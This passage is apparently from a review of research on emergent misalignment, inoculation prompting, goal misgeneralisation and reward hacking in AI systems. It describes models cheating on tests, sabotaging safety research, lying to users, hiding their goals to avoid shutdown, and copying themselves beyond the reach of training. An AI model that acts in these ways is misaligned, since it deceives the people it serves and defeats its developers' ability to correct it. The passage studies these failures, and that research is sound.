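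This explanation came after the results, and gradient descent follows Bayes' rule only very roughly. Evans says there is still no full explanation. He points out that neural networks can learn very specific habits, so it isn't obvious why a model doesn't learn to write insecure code without changing in other ways.

### A "toxic persona" inside the model

If a model adopts a character that it already represents, researchers should be able to find that character in its activations. Wang and colleagues searched for one with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into a very large number of directions, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on text like GPT-4o's pre-training data because they suspected that the important concepts formed during pre-training.

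The autoencoder found 2.1 million directions. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and kept the 1,000 directions whose activity had risen most. They then tested whether these directions affected the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of each one while the model was writing:

h_new = h + α·d

In this formula, h is the model's activation, d is the direction, and α sets how strongly and which way to push. Of the ten directions that stood out, the one with the clearest effect was active in text about toxic characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Pushing the original GPT-4o towards it made the model misaligned, and pushing misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the activations and saw the behaviour change.

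The character also appeared in some models' written reasoning. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for giving wrong answers. Its reasoning sometimes referred to taking on a "bad boy persona". A reward is only a number, so it contains much less information than a written answer. These rewards were still enough to produce broad misalignment, which suggests that the model already had something like a general bad character.

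In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to four models whose parameters are public and got similar results. Strengthening single directions made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for the origin of these directions and found many stories about villains and domination.

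*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which researchers removed one direction from a misaligned model's activations at every layer. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 17% to 0.25%. When they removed the same direction only from the changes that fine-tuning had made to the model, the rate fell no lower than 13%. The misbehaviour therefore depended on this direction, but most of the changes from fine-tuning were in other directions.

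### Distance from the training examples

A rival explanation does without characters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on prompts that resemble its training examples, as one would expect from any kind of learning. They measured the resemblance in the original model, before any fine-tuning:

distance = 1 − (x · μ) / (‖x‖ ‖μ‖)

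Here x is the model's activation for a new prompt and μ is its average activation over the training prompts. The distance is 0 when x and μ point in the same direction. The researchers fine-tuned several models on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, for 12 combinations of model and training set. They then scored how harmful or malicious the models' answers to 822 prompts were. Answers tended to be less harmful when the distance was greater, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The correlation was close to zero in the original models.

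The measure is a little weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which hides much of the variation between single prompts. They also reported the layer of each model with the best correlation, though the correlation appeared at many other layers too.

The researchers also found that the format of the training data matters. When they rewrote medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment dropped by an average of 52.5%. This may be because a code-like format is less like the ordinary questions in the test.

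Li and colleagues found that different training data can produce different internal changes, although the persona explanation might suggest that the change would always be the same. In one model, the directions they extracted after training on medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but the direction from insecure code was unrelated to the medical one (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, whereas removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3%.

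Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been told to be evil. In the instructed models, bad behaviour had no consistent relation to distance. The correlation averaged −0.08 and ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning doesn't give a model a general evil persona.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. An instruction to be evil is in every prompt, so there is no reason for its effect to fade with distance from some training set. A character learned from coding examples could well be strongest in conversations about code, as the rise from 20% to 65% in the original experiment suggests. The results do count against the simpler idea that one internal switch makes a model equally evil everywhere. Paraphrasing a question or adding a random token to its end also changed the model's behaviour a great deal,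 but the change had almost no relation to distance.

### Trying to train only the narrow rule

Neither explanation settles whether a model could learn the narrow habit without the broad change. Betley and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Turner and colleagues of models trained on malicious medical advice. It found that a model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, but this narrow solution needed a larger *parameter norm* (a measure of the overall size of the parameters) than a broadly misaligned solution that fitted the training data equally well. If training tends to find solutions with smaller parameters, it will usually arrive at the broad one.

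In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule in one fine-tuning task. They found no run that fitted the training data just as well but stayed better aligned on other subjects. This suggests that developers are unlikely to find the narrow solution by adjusting the usual settings, though a failed search in one task doesn't show that it can't be found.

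Changing the data works better. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish or seafood and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were normal, so they contradicted the rule "always be harmful", just as a banana contradicts "summer fruit". The model gave no misaligned answers to the eight usual questions, but it gave some when questions involved fishing or the sea, even if they weren't about recipes. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, the figure was 4.3%. Evans mentions stealing cargo from ships as an example.

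So the ordinary recipes had confined the bad behaviour to conversations about the sea, but within those conversations it still extended to questions that had nothing to do with food. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*.

They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% for the model trained on only 20% insecure code. A developer who asked only the usual questions would have found almost no misalignment in either model.

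Training on good examples afterwards removes more of the problem. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000, then tested GPT-4o with and without the Python prompt. About 0.4% of its answers were still misaligned with the prompt, ten times the rate without it. That rate is low, but Evans points out that even one seriously misaligned answer in a thousand would matter for a chatbot with a billion users.

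### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

The security-class experiment suggests a way to prevent the broad change. If a model learns a bad character because nothing else explains the examples, a developer can supply another explanation. *Inoculation prompting* does this by asking for the unwanted behaviour during training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrate it with a harmless example:

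1. They took short maths questions and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. They wanted a model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish.
2. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left the questions and answers alone.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the result in the usual way.
4. They removed the instruction and gave the model ordinary questions in English.

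The model almost always answered in English, and often in capitals. When the instruction in step 2 was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

The earlier calculation about daylight and fruit helps explain this, because an example pushes a model less when the model already gives the answer a high probability. Suppose a model answers English questions in Spanish 1% of the time without an instruction to do so, and 95% of the time with one. Each example then pushes it towards Spanish with a strength of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 without the instruction, but only 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 with it. The push towards capitals stays strong because the instruction doesn't mention them.

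Tan and colleagues then added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training data that cause emergent misalignment. The first contained insecure code, the second contained examples of cheating on tasks, and the third contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The sentence nearly eliminated the broad misalignment in all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it when the sentence was absent, which is further evidence that a model can learn the narrow rule.

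The sentence's meaning matters. A prompt of similar length and wording that didn't mention flawed code had no effect on the model trained on insecure code. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish. A similar test with Alice, a character who used capitals, worked less well.

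*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month, reported similar results in four other settings. One is close to the fruit problem. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambience always had high ratings and all other reviews had low ones. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model trained normally relied on ambience and did badly. The researchers also tried training prompts that told the model to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience, and the best of these recovered most of the lost accuracy. The fruit teacher could try this with a model that understands instructions by telling it during training that only summer fruit counts, then dropping that sentence afterwards.

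Another setting involved *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on programs that passed the one test shown in the question but failed on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for exactly that kind of program, the model wrote fewer of them afterwards. With two of the four prompts they tried, it wrote more correct programs than before training, although every training example was flawed in this way. The researchers think it still learned Python and how to follow instructions from those examples.

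The largest reported success comes from a 2025 Anthropic study, in which researchers let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks like those used to train the company's commercial models. The model became misaligned more broadly, and according to Evans it tried to sabotage safety research when the researchers had it work on real code. Dubiński and colleagues report that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has since begun using the technique to train Claude.

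### What inoculation costs

An inoculated model can still behave badly when given some instructions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" sentence, then tested it with other instructions. Harmless instructions, such as to be as truth-seeking as possible, also produced misaligned answers. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

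Even an instruction that contradicts the inoculation prompt can bring out the trained behaviour. In one experiment the training data included the 90 Hitler answers, all in a distinctive format, and the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When researchers asked for the model's name in that format without the inoculation prompt, most of the trained models almost never answered "Hitler". With the prompt restored, they did so nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models that had never been inoculated. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also led the models to answer "Hitler" a substantial share of the time. The results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt caused much less trouble.

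*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting (2026)* finds that the prompts that bring back more of the bad behaviour are closer, in the model's activations, to the prompt used in training. This would explain why an opposite instruction, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters", can also bring the behaviour back, since it shares its subject and most of its words with the training prompt.

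Anthropic's method may avoid some of this, because its model learned from answers it had written itself and reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested both conditions on a small scale, with models trained to give false answers to trivia questions. When they repeated the inoculation prompt after training, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to the usual eight questions were misaligned if another model had written its training data, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written the data itself. In a separate test with a different model, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the share of misaligned answers from 18.4% to 3.1%. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning.

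Inoculation can also suppress behaviour that the developer wants. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares several methods on a sports-related task whose training data contained both a wanted and an unwanted trait. The table shows how much of each trait remained. The unwanted trait is scored from 0 to 1.

| Model and trait | No inoculation | Inoculation of all examples | Inoculation of some examples |
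|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unwanted | 0.887 | 0.285 | 0.137 |
| Qwen, wanted | 89.7% | 19.3% | 96.2% |
| Gemma, unwanted | 0.769 | 0.194 | 0.124 |
| Gemma, wanted | 94.5% | 14.3% | 77.0% |
| OLMo, unwanted | 0.425 | 0.424 | 0.244 |
| OLMo, wanted | 49.5% | 25.8% | 48.5% |

When every example had the inoculation prompt, Qwen and Gemma lost most of the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. OLMo lost about half of the wanted trait and kept all of the unwanted one. If the wanted behaviour appears in training only after a strange instruction, the model may learn to show it only after that instruction.

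The last column uses the method of *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026). The developer finds some clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one, and gives them ordinary prompts. Only the mixed examples get the inoculation prompt. Like the winter orange in the fruit learner's training, the clean examples separate two traits that otherwise always appear together. The method depends on sorting the examples correctly. When examples with the unwanted trait were mistakenly included among the clean ones, more of that trait remained after training, at every error rate the researchers tried.

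Choosing the prompt is also difficult. Wichers and colleagues found that a prompt usually works better if it makes the model show the unwanted behaviour before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 across settings. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts written for this purpose often failed to draw out any bad behaviour, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. Small changes in wording can matter too. In a test of flattery, Wichers and colleagues got good results when they told a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct, but much worse results with "respond".

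Developers can instead apply the idea earlier, in midtraining. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented word that marks a kind of quarantine. The model still became more misaligned when a prompt hinted at its training conditions. Its misalignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine, and to 0.38 when it mentioned a sandbox.

### Guessing the side effect in advance

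To write an inoculation prompt, a developer has to know what the model might wrongly learn. This is now easy to guess for insecure code, but few people training a model on bird names would have thought to tell it that it was living in the nineteenth century.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, measured how well people can guess a training set's side effects. They built an automated search for training sets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way, such as making it resist being shut down or recommend self-harm. The search used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters and produced 6,575 training sets, most with about 150 examples each. Many also affected larger models and models from other developers.

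The researchers then asked people who work in machine learning to predict the effects of 64 training sets. They were right in 63% of trials, when guessing would have given 50%. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same sets. Because the researchers had searched for surprising effects, these results don't show how often ordinary training data have such effects. But Ye and colleagues cite a case in which they did. A set of business examples made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, and Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model.

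An accuracy of 86% makes it worth trying a language model as a check on training data before a developer uses them. But the test was easier than the real task. It offered so few options that guessing would be right 50% of the time, whereas a developer with a new training set has no list of possible side effects to choose from.

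## What goes wrong when a system acts on the pattern it learned?

A classifier that has learned the wrong rule for fruit mislabels some of the pictures people show it. A system that acts, such as a robot or a language model that operates software, also influences which cases it encounters. It can search for things that fit its rule, or make them, and the things that fit best may be ones the people who trained it never had in mind.

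Suppose the fruit teacher builds her classifier into a shopping robot and asks for fruit that will keep as long as possible. The classifier mistakes wax fruit for real fruit, and one in a thousand of the items it accepts is wax. If the robot bought an accepted item at random, it would bring home wax 0.1% of the time. Instead it compares n items and buys the one that keeps longest, which will be wax if any of them are:

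P(the robot buys wax) = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is about 63% with 1,000 items and over 99% with 5,000. The search now finds the classifier's mistakes, even though the classifier is no worse than before.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with flights. A booking assistant scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. It looks for weights that explain a customer's past choices. The customer dislikes all three, and her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the weights 1, −5 and 2 explain her choices equally well. The table shows one of those choices, followed by two new flights added here for illustration.

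| Flight | Customer's true score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, direct, night (she took it) | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night (she refused it) | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day (she refused it) | −13 | 3 |
| Cost 3, direct, day (new) | −3 | 3 |
| Cost 12, direct, night (new) | −15 | 14 |

The assistant has correctly learned that she hates stops. But it has also wrongly learned that she likes expensive night flights, so it books the worse of the two new options.

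### Smiles and happiness

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. What they learned would define the goals of more complex machines. Yudkowsky objected that a very powerful AI with such a goal might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that by then machines would recognise expressions better than people do and would not mistake smiley faces for happy people.

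Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, by imagining a training set with three smiles as positive examples and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. A rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits this set, and so does a rule that excludes them. The AI could perceive the difference between a face and a sculpture and still learn the first rule, because none of its examples showed that the difference mattered.

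Some new cases also raise questions that nobody considered when labelling the old ones. In Yudkowsky's example, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether to switch off a brain-damaged patient's life support.

Even a perfect rule for smiles would not be enough, because a smile isn't happiness. Yudkowsky expected such an AI to seem to work well while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire their faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard later suggested that people's expressions of agreement should correct the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky thought the AI would then mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying yes.

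Hibbard was partly right, because current language models can explain why forcing someone to smile doesn't make them happy. But a system can represent what people mean by happiness and still have learned to pursue something else. The model that endorsed the Charter in conversation and then picked the cheapest crew is a small example.

### Strawberries and burritos

Even a request much simpler than happiness can go wrong in this way. *Goal-concept identification*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, considers how to ask a powerful AI for a strawberry without getting a plastic or poisonous one. The page sets aside side effects, such as mugging someone for a strawberry, and philosophical doubts about what counts as one. It defines a *concept* as something that sorts states of the world into positive and negative cases. For an agent that only needs an acceptable result, the *goal concept*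 is the set of worlds it tries to steer towards.

Showing real strawberries to an AI's camera is the obvious way to teach it the concept of a strawberry, but these examples also fit the rule "whatever makes the camera show a strawberry". A plastic strawberry would satisfy that rule equally well.

Another Arbital discussion concerned teaching an AI to make burritos that are safe to eat. A teacher could include a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but she would have to think of every other poison too. Yudkowsky hoped that *conservative* concepts could reduce the number of poisons she had to think of. An AI with such a concept would make burritos similar to its positive examples, and since none of those contained toxin, its burritos probably wouldn't either.

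Paul Christiano (2016), an alignment researcher, replied by distinguishing two situations. In the first, people can only hope that the AI will extend the concept "burrito" to new cases as they would, and he felt hopeless about that. In the second, they define a burrito as whatever would be accepted, given enough time, by a judging process they can run. An AI able to form the concept "definitely a burrito" could then earn a high reward by making only things that fit it, so developers would not need to design its caution separately.

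Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build the judge. Recognising every possible poison seemed to him much harder than staying close to some sample burritos. An AI might also seize control of the judging machine, or use a poison that its builders didn't know about. Christiano thought the crux was how much more powerful than the AI the judge would have to be. If it examined only 1% of burritos, it could spend 50 times as much computation on each as the AI had spent making it, and the total cost would rise by only half:

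0.01 × 50 = 0.5

He thought a modest advantage would probably be enough, but said the biggest open problem in his approach was finding a way for the judge to win.

The fruit teacher's judge could be a botanist who cuts open one delivery in a hundred. This improves on a fixed set of photographs because she would examine what the robot actually brought, including wax peaches that nobody thought to photograph. But it works only if the robot can't tell which deliveries she will check and she can detect every kind of fake.

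### Goal misgeneralisation, specification gaming and incompetence

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines one of these failures. Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to train an *agent*, a system that acts, with a reward R. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs if the agent earns little of R in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward, R′.

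To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. One is that the agent is heading for some goal, and the other is that it is following a fixed program without one:

goal misgeneralisation: R is low, and p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ) on average

Here p_agent(τ) is the probability of the path averaged over many possible goals, and p_device(τ) is its probability averaged over many possible programs. Langosco and colleagues tested this in a small grid. When an agent moved to the place where its goal used to be, the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. When an agent got stuck after starting from a new position, the probability was 0.07. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

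Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation in a way that also covers systems trained without rewards. In the new situation, the model must be capable of the intended task, meaning that a better prompt or a little fine-tuning would make it succeed, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. The model does not have to desire that goal or represent it internally.

In *specification gaming*, by contrast, the feedback is wrong, so the behaviour that earns the highest score is not what the developers wanted. Reward hacking in training is one form. Bengio and colleagues mention an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but not better at giving correct answers. A system that games its specification scores well by the developers' measure, whereas one with a misgeneralised goal scores badly in the new situation. An incompetent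 system also scores badly, but it does not behave coherently.

Suppose the fruit teacher trains a robot to fetch fruit from an American market in July and rewards it for every piece.

| What the robot does | Reward | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| In January, it passes the oranges and searches every stall for peaches | low | goal misgeneralisation |
| It brings wax peaches, because the camera that counts its fruit accepts them | high | specification gaming |
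| In a market with a different layout, it drives into a wall | low | incompetence |

It is less clear whether the original classifier, which only labels photographs, can misgeneralise a goal. Shah and colleagues suggest that classifiers can, and give as an example the pneumonia models that relied on which hospital an X-ray came from. By their definition, a fruit classifier that rejects bananas has misgeneralised its goal if a little more training would make it accept them. Langosco and colleagues think it is difficult to separate goals from capabilities in a classifier.

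Real cases can also be unclear when we don't know which behavior training rewarded. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, gave detailed advice on shoplifting, although OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Perhaps it had seen few harmful requests in training and had learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded advice like this, which would make it specification gaming. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post that accompanied the paper by Shah and colleagues, suggests asking how the raters would have scored a polite refusal. The developers guessed that some raters would have preferred the refusal and others would not.

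### Coins, cheese and keys

In the earlier example, the program that ran to the right instead of collecting a coin was playing a video game called CoinRun. It started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin, which earned 10 points and was the only way to score. In training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin next to a wall at the right end. When they moved it, the program still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin.

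The number of coins an agent collects can hide this, because the agent may run into a coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their own agent's score hardly changed.

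The coin was next to a wall in training, so the agent might have learned to seek the wall rather than to run right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept running in all 114 trials. Yet the *critic*, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The two parts of the system had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained on the same rewards.

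In another game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is obviously a mistake, since following either colour or shape would have earned the same reward in training.

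In a third game, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to distinguish this behavior from simple incompetence. Its test mazes had at most three chests the agent could reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was still navigating well but valuing keys too highly.

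The goals that agents learn this way can be quite consistent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then learned to find a second kind of object. The researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and gave each object a chess-style rating. Ratings based on some of the pairs correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the other pairs, which object the agent would reach more often, although nothing in training required such consistency.

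Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training could last through the second, even when they were irrelevant to it. Shape usually mattered more than colour, unlike in the yellow gem experiment, so a developer cannot assume that every agent will favour the same feature.

### A misleading partner, unnecessary shields and vanishing trees

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changed each time. The agent gained reward for each correct visit, lost reward for each wrong one, and could see its total so far. In training, it sometimes had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order. It learned to follow the partner and to remember the order if the partner disappeared.

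The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles, losing reward the whole way, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it acted incompetently and got stuck near the top of the map, which did much less damage.

In another experiment, the agent moved around a 14 × 14 grid with five apples, five monsters and five shields. It gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster. Shields earned no points, but if a monster hit an agent carrying one, both the shield and the monster disappeared. One agent trained on games of 25 steps, when there were almost always monsters around. When it then played for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and it missed apples that an agent trained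 on 200-step games would have picked up. An agent trained on 100-step games behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200, because its games had included stretches without monsters.

The agent with the shields created the unfamiliar situation itself by destroying the monsters. A further experiment shows this more starkly. An agent earned a point for every tree it chopped down, in a grid with room for ten. The chance that a new tree would grow at each step depended on the number of trees left, n:

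r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × ln(1 + n) / ln 11)

With ten trees standing, the chance that a new one grows is 30%. With one it is about 9%, and with none it is one in a million. Early in training, the agent was so clumsy that it could only gain by chopping faster, so both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" fitted its experience. As it got better, it cleared nearly all the trees and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. When the researchers lowered the one-in-a-million minimum to zero, the agent cut down every tree and could never recover.

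### Language models and loopholes

Recent research on language models has studied specification gaming closely, partly because developers now train many models with automatic checkers. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on maths problems whose prompts contained a hint to the answer. The model learned to copy the hint, and it failed when they removed the hint or replaced it with a wrong one. Its written reasoning could hide the copying. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a similar setup, in which the checker checks only the last part of an answer. The hint has the right ending but a wrong beginning, so copying it earns the same reward as solving the problem.

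The two failures can be closely related, as the hint-copying model shows. As long as the hint is correct, the checker rewards copying it, which is specification gaming. If a wrong hint leads the model to a wrong answer, the same checker gives it no reward. That could count as goal misgeneralisation, provided a little tuning would get the model to solve the problem itself.

Other experiments measure how much a system's reward can rise without a similar improvement in the intended result. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that answered questions about charts earned reward only for using the right format. Its reward rose 4.7-fold, but its accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts older grid games for language models to play in text. Each game has a reward that the agent can observe and a hidden measure of safety.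 Training reliably raised the observed reward but did not improve safety and sometimes made it worse.

A long task gives a wrong goal more opportunities to matter. Suppose the learned and the intended goal call for different actions at one step in a hundred, independently of the other steps. Over 200 steps, the chance that they differ at least once is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that even a small difference in goals can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. Developers can use a second model to check each step, but the evidence that this works comes mainly from mathematics, where each step of a proof can be judged on its own. An agent can carry out every step correctly while pursuing the wrong goal, so checking its steps one by one may not reveal the problem.

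Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that correct rewards can also have a bad effect on a language model. They fine-tuned a billion-parameter model to play two characters equally often on multiple-choice questions, each headed "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly under heading A and refuses under heading B, and Bob does the reverse. The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions headed A, rewarding it only for correct answers.

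After this training, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under heading A and fell from 40% to zero under heading B, though the questions were identical. The original model had scored 65%, so the ability to answer had not disappeared. In another version, the headings were years. After training on questions from 2025, the model did badly on those from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 questions did not improve its results for 2027. A developer who kept retraining such a model on recent tasks would find that it always did badly on the next year's. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that they built these failures into the model on purpose and that failures that arise naturally may look quite different.

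### Why good behaviour in training may not reveal the goal

Alice and Bob differed in behaviour, so testing under both headings would have revealed the problem. Shah and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a model has an unintended goal but also understands its own situation. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training selects models by how well they behave in training situations.
2. A model with the intended goal behaves well in those situations.
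3. A different model has another goal, and knows that its developers will shut it down if it behaves badly.
4. Being shut down would prevent it from achieving that goal, so it behaves well too.
5. Both models therefore get the same score, and the score alone can't determine which of them training will produce.

If training produces the second model, it may act against its developers once it expects to succeed.

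The argument does not depend on mistakes in the feedback, but its other assumptions are more open to challenge. The second model must have a good deal of information about its training and a goal that extends beyond it, and must never reveal that goal through its behaviour. The first step also holds only if developers judge models by behaviour alone. If they could read a model's goals from its activations, they could tell the two models apart, though training against such a test might produce a model whose activations also hide its goals.

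*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if the training situations don't distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, training *may* produce an agent that pursues the other goal elsewhere. How likely this is depends on inductive bias, the subject of the earlier dispute about simplicity, so equal scores don't make the two models equally likely.

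A calculation by Barzdukas and colleagues shows how much can depend on where training starts. Imagine a model that is a fixed set of characters, and let training change only the probability wᵢ that it answers as character i. If two characters i and j both earn the highest possible average reward r*, and r̄ is the model's current average, then

rate of change of ln(wᵢ / wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) × (r* − r̄)

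The reward doesn't favour either the well-meaning character or the deceptive one. Training makes whichever is more probable at the start even more probable, until the average reaches r*.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that good conduct carries over to new situations less reliably than skill does, contrary to what people often expect, because a bias towards simplicity helps capable behaviour generalise more than it helps intended behaviour. The argument makes some sense. An agent that misjudges where walls are will do badly whatever it is looking for, so training corrects the mistake repeatedly. A wrong goal doesn't hurt the agent's performance until it meets a situation where the right goal would call for different actions.

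A model could also cause harm without plotting anything. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's meetings with friends, always in restaurants. When the pandemic begins, she asks for a video call. The assistant has an accurate model of her preference, but its goal is to book restaurants, so it tells her falsely that vaccinated people can't catch the disease, and she agrees to go out. Its training never included a pandemic, and nobody could list in advance all the conditions that stay constant during training.

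### Are the experiments contrived?

Critics of these experiments think they show weak systems in unusual environments. The agent that followed a misleading partner had no chance to keep learning, and a more capable one would have noticed its falling score. The tree-chopping agent did learn the right strategy in the main experiment. After ten examples of sums with two unknown values, Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, responded to 6 + 2 with a question about the value of 6. This looks more like careless imitation of the examples than pursuit of a goal.

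The researchers also adjusted and selected their examples. According to *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, the agent in the monster game at first ran away instead of collecting shields, so they made the monsters faster. They also tested whether a language model that had summarised news would invent facts when summarising essays. It sometimes did, but it behaved strangely rather than competently, so they left the example out. Shah and colleagues accept that examples designed to display the failure are weak evidence of how common it is.

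Not every case was contrived. The agent with the misleading partner came from someone else's project, and nobody had to induce its tendency to follow a bad guide. The definition also excludes agents that have simply lost their abilities, and counting the keys an agent carried was one way to check for that. So the experiments establish that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal after correct feedback, but not that this usually happens.

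Greater capability might make the problem better or worse. A more capable agent could recognise sooner that its rewards had dropped, and continued training could then correct it. But *More examples of goal misgeneralization* points out that an AI with the wrong goal could copy itself to a server where training no longer affected it. Further feedback would then come too late, as it did for the agent that had cut down the last tree.

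## Can a learner notice that its task is ambiguous and ask?

A learner could avoid some mistakes that feedback would correct too late if it recognised that its training had left the answer open and asked someone first. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, called this problem *inductive ambiguity identification*. They wanted a learner to tell its users when the training data do not determine the label of a new case, and to ask only when necessary.

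In her 2016 talk for MIRI, Jessica Taylor used the example of the cat classifier described earlier, whose training pictures show only house cats and dogs. When given a picture of a wild cat, the classifier should report that the picture is ambiguous. A person can then decide whether it counts as a cat, and the developers learn that their training set needs pictures of wild cats.

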